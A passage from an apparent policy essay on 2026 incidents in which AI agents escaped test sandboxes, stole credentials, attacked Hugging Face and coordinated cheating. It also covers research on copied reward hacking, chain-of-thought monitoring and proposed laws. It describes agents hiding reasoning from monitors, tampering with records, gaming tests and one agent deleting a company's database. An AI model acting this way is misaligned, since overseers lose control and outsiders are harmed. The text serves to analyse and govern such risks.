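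Both limits depend on the company's monitoring. To test that kind of monitoring, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's chain of thought. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same, because they still had to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks.

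METR had access to internal models and unpublished information at all four companies. But it admits that any of them could have withdrawn without the public knowing. It also admits leaving out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly support and that mattered little to its conclusions. The July incident supported both parts of METR's judgement, because OpenAI did not notice the stolen key for six days, but when agents used it conspicuously, the company stopped them the same day.

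Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies on similar reasoning. It first claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without detection. It lists two limitations of this claim: the models might have more of this ability than the company believes, and this could change suddenly as models grow. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models had been low in July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

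If agents can't stay hidden because they lack the skill, that fact becomes less reassuring as their abilities improve, unless monitoring improves as fast.

By November, some people inside the companies thought monitoring was falling behind. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an article on the news site Axios. The sources said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. They also said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a "cover story" for the monitors to read.

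If that is accurate, it undermines the main reason METR gave in the spring for expecting monitors to work. However, the sources are anonymous, and the article doesn't describe the tests. "Difficult to contain" could mean anything from another sandbox that an agent could get out of to an agent that resisted a determined effort to shut it down, and only the second would contradict METR's finding. Nothing in the article suggests that a model has copied itself out of either company. Still, the accounts of so many insiders are hard to dismiss, especially when neither company denied them. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

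Mills reports that staff at both companies were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Doing so would make it harder for outsiders to misuse the models, but would do nothing about a rogue deployment inside the company, where a model already has the hardware it needs and the company pays for it. Anthropic's spokesperson made a similar point, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

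## Does the danger come mainly from human choices?

Even an agent hiding inside an AI company would run on chips that people bought and through a harness that people wrote. Many critics of the phrase "runaway AI" conclude that the danger comes from those people. Dubach makes this argument about the July attack, saying that the agents took many steps without approval but that people had chosen the goal, the test, the tools, the computing power and the permissions.

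The claim that the danger comes mainly from human choices can mean at least three things, and people often switch between them when they argue about it. It may mean only that an agent does nothing until a person builds and runs it. That is almost trivially true, and it doesn't help anyone decide what to do differently. It also becomes less informative as agents start other agents. In the Palisade experiment, a person started the chain of copies in Canada, but no person started the copy in India.

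The claim that the danger comes mainly from human choices may instead mean that the people in charge could have prevented the harm by making a different, ordinary choice. This reading is more useful because it can be checked against the evidence in each case. In its strongest form, the claim is that the agent only did what it was told, so whatever went wrong was already in the instructions. Yann LeCun's remark about agents doing exactly what people asked is an example of this form.

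### Would an ordinary choice have prevented it?

Several of OpenAI's choices may well have contributed to the July attack. The company gave its agents some impossible tasks, switched off safeguards, trained its research model to be persistent, and in June let a run continue after a security tool had flagged it.

The impossible tasks clearly mattered, and so did the time the agents had to work on them. OpenAI found that agents with harder tasks could be more likely to join the message board and the attack, and that agents that reasoned more were also more likely to do so. Some had reasoning budgets far larger than any the company sells. Smaller budgets would probably have reduced the trouble. Removing every impossible task would have been harder than cutting budgets, because even the test's makers could only estimate how many there were.

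OpenAI also argues that the guardrails in its ordinary products would have detected the attack. It says its hacking classifiers would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym, and the model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each record the company tested.

The point about classifiers proves little, because ExploitGym requires working attacks, so a classifier that blocks hacking would also have flagged an agent that took the test honestly. The experiments with the reviewing model are better evidence, since that model evaluates individual actions, but OpenAI calls them preliminary and ran them on an attack it already knew about.

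OpenAI has since extended its chain-of-thought monitoring to research. It says the present system, had it been running in July, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But an alert helps only if somebody acts on it, and on 27 June staff received one, worked out what the agents were doing, and let them continue.

That decision is the best evidence that people could have prevented the attack, because stopping the run would have done little more than delay a test. But OpenAI's later restrictions failed to contain the agents. After the outage of 4 July, it removed the agents' shared login, blocked the routes they had used and rebuilt the package store. These changes seemed to work at first, as three early attempts to reach outside addresses failed. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC, agents were on the internet again,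 and by the next afternoon they had a new way to leave one another messages.

This is as close as the record comes to an experiment on the thesis. Closing the known holes did not prevent the harm, because the agents found another that nobody had known about. Cancelling the test, or running it on machines with no connection to anything else, surely would have prevented it. A reader who commented on Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* asked why OpenAI had not done that. OpenAI's reason was that agents need to install software as they work. It could have copied the software onto isolated machines beforehand, though that would have been less convenient. So an ordinary choice would have prevented the attack, but it had to be more drastic than repairing a fault.

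In the tests supplied by Irregular where someone had left a connection open by mistake, closing it would have prevented the intrusions, whatever the models were like. AISI, by contrast, had opened the connection on purpose, which left the prompt as the main limit on what its agents did. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* points out that this prompt listed the networks in and out of scope but did not specify how agents could use the public internet.

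All these mistakes are ordinary, so the next one may be preventable, but preventing every one will be harder. Suppose 100 organisations test capable agents and each has a 2% chance per year of leaving a gap like these. The chance that none of them does in a given year is 0.98^100, or about 13%. Researchers told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

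### Did the agents only do what they were told?

After the July attack, one expert told Scientific American, "It was asked to do something, and it did it." In *The AI did exactly what it was told, and that's the problem*, Kervin (2026) summed up the case by saying that "nobody told them not to".

The instructions for ExploitGym contradict both statements. They limited each agent to one particular weakness and said it would fail if it used any other route. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents discussed this limit extensively and worked very hard to get around it.

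Some agents followed orders, but the orders came from other agents. The AI that analysed the reasoning of the 100 agents that joined during the attack's busiest hour classified 25 as responding to an assignment or a division of labour. Another agent noted, in the investigators' paraphrase, that its task did not instruct agents to help each other and that the message board was therefore risky. OpenAI had not told any of the agents to attack a company, but it had trained its research model to work with other agents, which helps explain why so many obeyed.

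Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"*, compare an agent to a genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher regrets. They argue that nobody can list every exception to a request, and that people understand each other only because a reasonable listener guesses what the speaker means. They borrow an example from a 1987 book by Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, in which somebody asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told yes, but can't find it because it is in the cells of the eggplant.

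The proposed "genie coefficient" would measure how far an agent's actions depart from what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean. An agent can go wrong by reading a request too literally, for example by changing your phone number because you asked it to deal with spam calls. It can also do what you meant but cause harm along the way, for example by posing as millions of buyers in an online queue to get you a concert ticket. The measure excludes plain errors and prompt injection.

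The idea works well for ordinary mishaps. In *AIs as Modern Genies*, Raghavan and Schneier (2026) mention an agent that hit a problem during a routine task at a company in April and, in trying to solve it, deleted the company's database and all its backups. They suggest that older software would probably have crashed or frozen, whereas an agent keeps going in a direction its owner doesn't want.

It also partly fits the British case. Schneier read the prompt that AISI had published and concluded that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking them. A comment under his post quotes the prompt as telling agents not to give up if their first approach failed and to try different methods and tools. An agent with those instructions, an open internet connection and no rule about outsiders could find many loopholes. But loopholes alone don't explain the runs described in Scientific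 American's *AI agents went rogue again*, in which agents overstepped although they could have completed the task as intended.

The genie analogy fits the July attack worst. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, Schneier wrote that the model stole a solution because it "didn't understand the difference" between that and a proper attack. He added that testers could now specify that stolen answers don't count, though a clever genie would find some other way. He wrote this weeks before the investigators published their evidence. The instructions had in effect already ruled out stolen answers, and the agents drew the distinction correctly in their chains of thought. Hundreds of them then worked on making a cheat look honest, which they would have had no reason to do if they had merely misunderstood the task.

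Schneier's account also puts less blame on people than one might expect. He and Raghavan treat genie behaviour as a property of the model and the harness together. When an AI system betrays the reasonable meaning of an instruction, they write, "that's the AI's misbehavior, not the user's." One reader objected strongly, arguing that a construction company that knowingly uses steel with a 10 to 15% collapse rate can't excuse itself by saying it never intended the bridge to fall. That argument is persuasive about developers, and about businesses that know how often their agents fail, but it is harsher on a man who only wanted to book a gym class.

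### Cheating that spreads

Nobody at OpenAI chose to give the July agents a message board, although staff had known about an earlier one and left it running. The agents invented such boards repeatedly, so it is hard to attribute them to one unusual run. Other agents had started one by a different method about five hours before the main board appeared. Cotra lists two more boards in the same package store and at least two places on the open internet where agents also communicated.

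Vaid (2026), a researcher at Harvard Business School, measured how much difference a group can make. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, published in November, describes 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, with each agent counted once for every round it worked. Vaid fixed the design and predictions in writing before each experiment.

Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test and told agents that couldn't complete the task to write "ABORT" and explain why. An agent could cheat by writing a program that recognised the faulty test's input and returned the wrong answer.

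Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, each agent could open a file showing the programs its teammates had submitted in the previous round and whether an automatic check had accepted them. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, when the file was still empty, a third of the agents in teams cheated without any example to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents read that sentence, 30 out of 68 cheated, compared with 4 out of 68 team agents who had an empty file and no such sentence. This is evidence that human choices matter, since a person wrote the sentence. But the sentence was accurate and looked harmless, and few people would have expected it to lead to cheating.

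To find out why agents copied, Vaid showed them the same cheat and changed only the words around it. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid added that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated anyway.

The results suggest two causes. The label "accepted" works as a kind of permission, and agents often cited it in their reasoning. The file also gave them a method that passed, when no honest program could. Vaid also looked for this permission inside a small open-weight model, using a scale where 0 is the model's internal state when working alone and 1 is its state when told it is allowed to cheat. The model scored 0.49 after seeing a cheat labeled "accepted" and 0.35 after seeing the same cheat without a label. The margins of error overlap, so the difference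 is only weak evidence.

Vaid then built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, nothing was labelled, and one planted agent always cheated. The share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted agent to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When these networks moved on to a second problem, no agent cheated. Cheating lasted longer in agents that continued the same conversation. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty file, compared with 32% of those that had seen none. The gap almost disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

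Honest agents could help if they spoke up early. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, only 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% still copied a cheat that the check had accepted.

The 94% rate may not hold in other settings. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. Every task was a programming problem with one bad test. Details that seem minor also changed the result: 48 of 84 agents copied a cheat that another agent had written, but only 11 of 84 copied one written by the experimenters. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's, so which company made a model is a poor predictor of whether it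 will cheat.

Even so, the study should worry a deployer who tests agents one at a time. Suppose 7% of agents cheat when alone, so the deployer expects about one cheat from a team of 16. If the agents act independently at first, the chance of at least one cheat is 1 − 0.93^16, or 69%. If one agent cheats, the check accepts the cheat, and 94% of the other 15 agents copy it, the next round will contain about 15 cheats. So either almost none of the team cheats or almost all of it does, and the average describes neither outcome. The percentages come from different experimental conditions, so this is only a rough calculation, but it explains how a group can surprise someone who has tested each member alone.

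This makes groups hard to predict from tests of single agents, but a deployer could test whole teams, with shared files and some impossible tasks, and measure how often cheating spreads. It is much harder to anticipate what a group will build for itself. Vaid's agents received their shared file from the experimenter, whereas the July agents made their own. The July agents also expected the scorer to reject their cheat and spread it anyway, which fits Vaid's finding that rejection offers little protection.

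### People or models?

The July attack required both a badly contained test and models inclined to cheat. To say that one was "mainly" responsible, we have to hold the other fixed and see how much difference the first makes.

The same model can behave very differently depending on its conditions. The share of GPT-5.6 Luna agents that cheated rose from 7% to 94% because of what was in a file. OpenAI's models could become more than a hundred times less likely to break into infrastructure when given the harness and instructions that customers get. But models also differ greatly from one another under the same conditions. The accepted cheat that almost every Luna agent copied had no effect on Claude Opus 5.5. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs with unsanctioned actions, although GPT-5.6 Sol was tested in nearly as many runs. On these figures, neither people's choices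 nor the models' tendencies are clearly the main cause.

Some of the models' tendencies are human choices too, since people trained them. Anthropic knew what it was removing when it dropped the exercises that rewarded Mythos 5 for accepting failure. But developers who choose a training method don't choose everything that results from it. OpenAI rewarded some agents for getting around limits because it had not noticed what they were doing. It adds that people often want a clever agent to find a hidden shortcut, which makes the line difficult to draw in training. If every unintended result of training counts as a human choice, the claim that the danger comes mainly from human choices means only that people built the models, which is trivial.

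### Was it foreseeable?

People can still deserve blame for something they did not choose, if they could have foreseen it. An event is foreseeable in this sense if somebody had predicted that kind of event in writing and the people in charge knew of precautions they could afford. They need not have known the details. A shopkeeper who leaves ice on the steps can foresee a fall without knowing who will slip.

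The closest precedent was OpenAI's own. Its September 2024 system card for o1, a safety report accompanying the new model, described a hacking exercise in which the target failed to start because of a bug. The model scanned the network, found that a mistake had left the host machine's controls accessible, and used them to start a new copy of the target that printed the flag the model was supposed to find. OpenAI considered this benign, but noted that the model had gathered more resources when its goal proved impossible and had used them in an unexpected way.

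The o1 incident had much in common with the July attack, on a smaller scale: a broken task, a model that kept trying, a gap in the sandbox and a flag obtained in an unintended way. The main differences were that o1 stayed on OpenAI's machines, harmed nobody and acted alone. Anyone who read the system card therefore had 22 months' notice that this kind of incident might happen, but no warning of how large it might be.

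There were other warnings. OpenAI had been writing about reward hacking for a decade, since it described a program that circled to collect points in a boat-racing game instead of finishing the race. AISI had documented models cheating in tests, as Dubach notes, and METR had warned in May about rogue deployments. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

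By early summer this was already happening. OpenAI has since traced the first file that an agent left in the package store to 20 April. On 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack, agents in training found six Hugging Face users' login tokens exposed on the internet. They used the tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a relay for their own traffic. OpenAI found no evidence linking this to the intrusion that Hugging Face later reported. It is unclear whether anybody at OpenAI noticed the stolen logins at the time, although one team did see forbidden internet use around then.

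The case against foreseeability rests on how new the July attack was. According to IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, it was the first known case in which an AI system, acting outside its developer's intentions, picked a target and carried out an attack from beginning to end. OpenAI calls the causes "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Cotra, who studies such risks professionally, lists five things she got wrong before she began investigating. She had imagined a few agents escaping separately and suspected that reports of notes between them were garbled. She had not expected agents to risk their own scores for other agents, or to tamper with their own records. Six months earlier, the typical public case of reward hacking was a single agent editing a test so that it would pass.

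Her surprise is good evidence that few people could have foreseen a thousand agents cooperating, but OpenAI's staff didn't need to foresee that to stop a test. They only needed to expect that agents with impossible tasks might get out of the sandbox and cheat, which they had watched happen in June.

They also had precautions available. OpenAI was already monitoring chains of thought in its internal coding tools, and within weeks of the attack it extended this to training and testing. Dubach points out that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was already telling organisations to keep ordinary security controls around AI tools that look for weaknesses. All of this looks easier in hindsight than it was, since security teams see many false alarms. With that caveat, OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

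AISI has less of an excuse than OpenAI had in June, because the danger was no longer unheard of. AISI's agents began to act against outsiders around 25 July, four days after OpenAI had announced that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. AISI nonetheless left internet access open without live monitoring designed to catch such behaviour.

### Competition

A common explanation for why capable people pass up cheap precautions is that no company can afford to be careful alone. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and a short delay, and saves the company $3 million in expected damage. If a rival uses the delay to take $4 million worth of business, the company loses $5 million to save $3 million, so it skips the precaution. If both companies take the precaution, neither loses business, and each spends $1 million to save $3 million. Each company can therefore make a sensible decision that leaves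 both worse off, and neither can fix this alone.

Persistence is the best real example. OpenAI calls it crucial for solving complex tasks but acknowledges that it can make misalignment worse. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 to accept failure, but released the other version, which its staff found more usable. If one company's agents stop at the first obstacle, customers with hard jobs will probably choose a competitor whose agents don't. That gives companies a clear incentive to train for persistence, though no document so far proves that competition decided either company's training.

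Schneier applies the argument to the whole world and considers limits on access, export controls, kill switches and pauses in research all futile. Most of these measures work only within one country and don't affect models that people run themselves. He writes that any American lead is now only a few months and that Moonshot's free Kimi K3 performs about as well as its American rivals. If he is right, someone else will run a dangerous agent even if one company holds back.

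This is a serious argument about the long run, but competition explains the recorded incidents less well. AISI sells nothing and has no competitors, yet it made much the same mistakes as the companies. MJ Rathbun's operator had no competitors either. Several of the missing precautions, such as adding one more sentence to a prompt, would have taken almost no time. Competition gives companies a reason to train agents that don't give up, but it doesn't explain well why a test was accidentally left connected to the internet.

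Companies can also stop when they want to. On 25 July OpenAI halted all training and use of the research model and the models derived from it, without waiting for its rivals to do the same. OpenAI had just embarrassed itself in public, so the halt is weak evidence of what it would do without public scrutiny. But the decision was OpenAI's, and it could have acted a month earlier.

Schneier's essay contains some evidence against his conclusion that control is futile. He complains that American companies restrict their best hacking models because they fear that the government would otherwise ban them. Those restrictions prevented Hugging Face from using OpenAI's or Anthropic's leading models to analyse the attack, so it turned to GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. That may be a good reason to change the restrictions, but companies that limit a valuable product in this way are evidently responding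 to the government as well as to their competitors.

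## Which controls would help, and who answers for an agent?

A test machine with no internet connection, or one more sentence in a prompt, would have prevented some of the incidents of 2026. Such controls guard against carelessness, but they don't stop a person from releasing an agent on purpose or change what a model tends to do when it is stuck.

### Careless tests and careless owners

An owner's simplest protection is to give an agent less access. The agent can have its own email account instead of the owner's, a spending limit, and a harness that requires the owner's approval before any irreversible action. In *Agents of Chaos*, Ash could wipe its email set-up because it could run any command on its machine. But permissions limit only the access the owner grants. In July, OpenAI's agents used Hugging Face credentials they had found exposed on the internet, and no permission setting at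 OpenAI could have revoked them.

Developers therefore also need to isolate the agent. Anthropic admits that before the summer it relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. When outside organisations test its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards, it now asks them to use a sandbox that connects only to the model, unless the test needs the internet. It also asks them to check the connection before every evaluation, confirm that the task is solvable, and have the model try to break out beforehand, offline and under close supervision.

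Anthropic wants prompts to state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts ("You do not have internet access"). The factual version was false in the Irregular tests. The new wording is an improvement, but the July agents spent days trying to get around clear instructions about which solutions counted.

OpenAI has rebuilt its research network so that breaking into one machine should not be enough to reach the internet. It had also tested its old sandbox, but the agents got out through flaws nobody had known about. A model that is better than the testers at finding flaws may also get out of the rebuilt network, so both companies have added live monitoring.

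OpenAI now monitors the chain of thought whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. According to Fortune (2026), the system is designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most severe alerts, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 19 July, the first runs were stopped about five and a half hours after the first alert, so the rule would be a large improvement if people follow it. Anthropic's new classifier can act sooner, because it blocks an attempted escape before the harness runs the tool call.

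Monitoring takes computing power and staff time. Virtualization Review (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the work it covers. Suppose 100 runs in a million contain a serious escape attempt, and a monitor catches 95 of them but also flags one in a thousand harmless runs. Staff would get about 1,000 false alarms and 95 real ones, and might stop taking the alerts seriously. Anthropic's reviewers have already dismissed some real problems as false positives when checking automated warnings about faulty training exercises.

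Anselm Küsters (2026), of the think tank CEP, argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that nobody has solved this problem. He thought OpenAI's monitors had missed the July attack, but OpenAI later explained that the monitors had not been running on those tests. His general point still stands, because finding misbehaviour in one record afterwards is much easier than picking it out of millions as it happens.

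Monitors also depend on models writing down what they are really doing. Developers try not to reward or punish a model for its chain of thought, since this could teach it to hide its reasoning. Anthropic found that it had accidentally rewarded or punished models for their chain of thought in a fraction of its training runs. In October, METR urged companies to protect their monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

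### Training models to stop

OpenAI is expanding training that rewards models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It is also building exercises that teach agents to distrust instructions from other agents that lack the authority to give them, such as the "GO" that overcame one agent's doubts in July.

To test what happens without such care, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real exercises in which cheating could earn a reward. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other companies and gave advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave as much. This is good evidence that faulty exercises can cause the behaviour seen in the summer, but weaker evidence of how much of it they did cause, because Anthropic deliberately concentrated the worst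 exercises in one training run.

Removing faulty training exercises is slow. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its exercises for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for faults. A well-intended reward can also teach the wrong behavior. In February, the company discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview, partly because the model was adding too many disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. A developer that rewards a model for stopping safely could likewise get one that has learned to look safe, so it needs another way to check whether the model is safe.

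### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside investigators are one way to check on AI developers. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR evaluators began work inside Anthropic in October 2026. They have access similar to an employee's, and the company cannot veto their reports. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Outsiders can read this material and publish their conclusions. In November, OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These groups publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

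METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an early report on how much AI is speeding up the company's research, shows the limits of this approach. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could help other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe which conclusions depended on them, so readers at least know what they have to take on trust.

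The evaluators also work by agreement with the company they are evaluating. Küsters prefers the example of aviation, where independent accident investigators examine test flights as well as ordinary ones. Investigators with legal powers could enter a company that didn't want them there, which is the kind of company that most needs investigating.

### Identify self-sovereign agents or ban them?

Reforms inside AI companies don't reach somebody who downloads a free model and releases it as an art project. That person still needs computing power, so an obvious control is for the companies that rent it out to check their customers' identities. Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional that nobody should be able to open an anonymous cloud account with access to large-scale computing. Payment companies could similarly check who owns a wallet. Someone could pass these checks and still release an agent,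 but the authorities could then identify them. The checks fail when an agent runs on stolen machines, hires a person to open its accounts or rents chips from volunteers who don't check identities.

Ball would also give every agent a permanent identifier, much like an American's Social Security number. Most identifiers would lead to a human who answers for the agent. A self-sovereign agent would have its own identifier, and if it committed crimes, businesses would refuse to deal with it and the authorities would freeze its assets. Law-abiding self-sovereign agents could earn money but would face limits on buying property or operating machinery. People could still speak anonymously online.

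Ball opposes a ban because an agent that can't work legally has only illegal ways to pay for its computing, so a ban could create the criminals it was meant to prevent. Many people oppose the War on Drugs for the same reason. He also considers blacklisting every self-sovereign agent built on the same model when one of them offends. He hopes this would give AI systems that design their successors a reason to align them well. The penalty may not be enough to do that, since many of the July agents were willing to end their own runs for a test score.

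The best argument for banning self-sovereign agents is that, unlike a drug ban, it would leave little unmet demand. Their customers want articles or computer code, which an agent with an owner can supply just as well. A ban might also deter the people most likely to release such agents, since founders and artists who give interviews have more to lose than drug gangs do.

A ban also does not have to catch every agent. In the earlier example, each copy starts 0.10 new copies a day and people remove 0.08. If hosting companies turned away three in ten new copies, the start rate would fall to 0.07, below the removal rate, and the population would shrink. Under Ball's system, a well-behaved agent could save up for more copies, and if its behaviour later changed, there would be no owner to compensate anyone.

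Ball could correctly reply that a ban gives honest agents a reason to hide, and that no country can impose one on all the others, but both objections also apply to his own plan. Identifiers are useless unless hosting companies refuse agents that lack them, and an agent could move to a country that doesn't require one. The two proposals need almost the same checks, but differ over whether to give an identifier to an agent that has no owner. As long as hardly any such agents exist, refusing them seems safer, because a government can lift a ban more easily than it can recall agents that have spread. If many appear despite a ban and most turn out to be harmless, Ball's argument will be much stronger.

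Either system would take years to set up. Ball says hardly anyone is working on even the basics. He expects an effort led by the US government to fail, partly because Americans distrust federal identification schemes, and thinks a private organisation may be better placed to build one.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Most capable agents still run on models that a company hosts and can turn off. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would require large American companies to keep the ability to stop a model and cut off its users, and to report serious incidents within 15 days. After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying. A company could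 appeal but would have to comply in the meantime.

The bill applies to systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, and to companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. An incident counts if a system sabotages a shutdown, conceals its actions from a monitor or pursues a goal its developer did not intend. Unintended behaviour that kills ten people or causes $100 million in damage also counts.

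The July agents pursued goals that OpenAI had not intended, but the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. Tom's Hardware concludes that an identical attack would not appear to trigger the emergency power. The government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which Hugging Face's servers were not. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", which surely includes ExploitGym.

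The exemption has a sensible purpose, since testers have to provoke bad behaviour to find it and would do so less if every success counted as a national emergency. An exemption that ended as soon as a system affected anybody outside the test would still serve that purpose, but would not exempt cases like July's. The draft is dated 13 July, before the public knew of the attack, which may explain why it lacks such a limit.

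A kill switch would have made little difference in July anyway, because OpenAI could stop its agents and did so once it understood what they were doing. The duty to report incidents would be more useful, but the same exemption applies to it.

The US government can already take a hosted model offline by blunter means, such as restricting who may use it. Tom's Hardware reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had no way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until 1 July.

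Lieu said on 6 August that Congress needed to pass the bill this year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). If the bill doesn't pass before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### What open-weight models change

Isolation and narrow permissions work with any model, because they depend on the harness and the computer. Most of the other controls are weaker for open-weight models. The company that publishes the weights can't monitor the copies, and users can train away a model's tendency to stop. Evaluators can examine an open-weight model more freely than a closed one, but if they find a serious fault after its release, nobody can recall the model.

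The AI Kill Switch Act would mostly miss these models too. It targets companies that offer a model through a hosted service or something similar, and it exempts personal, academic and non-commercial use. A shutdown order could not reach a copy on someone's own machine. Identifiers tied to a model family would also be easier to evade, since anyone can alter an open-weight model and rename it.

Checks by hosting companies are the most reliable, because the most capable open-weight models need expensive chips that most people have to rent. These checks will matter less as smaller models improve, because people can run agents on those models at home without a hosting company.

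Governments could forbid new open-weight releases. That would slow the improvement of the models available to self-sovereign agents, but the existing models would stay in circulation. A ban would also achieve little unless China joined, because developers there publish many of the best open-weight models. It would also take tools away from defenders such as Hugging Face, which relied on a Chinese open-weight model after the July attack.

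### Who is liable?

An agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it or send it to prison. Any legal responsibility has to rest with a person or company behind it. This may be the developer that trained the model, the operator that runs the agent, or the owner it acts for, and these are often the same person or company.

The law is fairly clear that owners cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the agent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot had given a grieving customer wrong information about a discount. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, has barred a similar defence by statute since January 2026. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that caused harm cannot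 argue that the system caused the harm autonomously.

The victim still has to prove the rest of the case, usually that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. It is important whether the harm was foreseeable, and after the summer of 2026, a company that connects a hacking test to the internet without live monitoring will find it hard to argue that it wasn't. If a court ever identified MJ Rathbun's operator, that person would have to explain why they left the agent running for six days after it attacked Scott Shambaugh.

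A developer is harder to hold liable for an agent that somebody else set up, because the developer can blame the operator's instructions. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes this easier for some victims. It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product, so a victim has to prove a defect but not carelessness. A business that substantially modifies a model can become liable as its manufacturer. However, only individuals can claim, so the directive would not help a company such as Hugging Face. It also excludes open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

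Criminal law usually requires intent. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, mostly punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and nothing suggests that OpenAI's staff intended their agents to do so. Someone who releases an agent to break into computers is at greater legal risk. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself across the early internet and did far more damage than he expected. An appeals court upheld his conviction because he had intended the unauthorised access, even if he had not intended the damage.

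That precedent would not clearly cover an operator who neglects an agent after giving it a harmless goal. Legislators could make it a crime to release a self-sustaining agent recklessly. Ball thinks people might one day regard deliberately releasing such an agent as a crime.

Sometimes nobody can find the operator. In many countries a victim can sue an unknown defendant and ask a court to order companies to hand over their records. This works if a hosting, payment or model company knows who its customer is, which is another reason for identity checks. If the agent runs an open-weight model on a stolen machine, there may be no useful record, and the victim can only ask websites to remove the agent's accounts. In Britain, victims of hit-and-run drivers can claim from a fund that motor insurers pay for. A levy on AI and computing companies could compensate victims of untraceable agents in the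 same way, though it would not stop the agents.

### The European Commission and the research exemption

The EU's AI Act requires companies that build the most powerful models to evaluate the dangers and take steps to limit them, but it exempts research, testing and development on models not yet on the market. The duty to report serious incidents applies to models on the market. Küsters concludes that the July attack probably falls outside the reporting rules, because the test was internal and OpenAI had not released the model mainly responsible.

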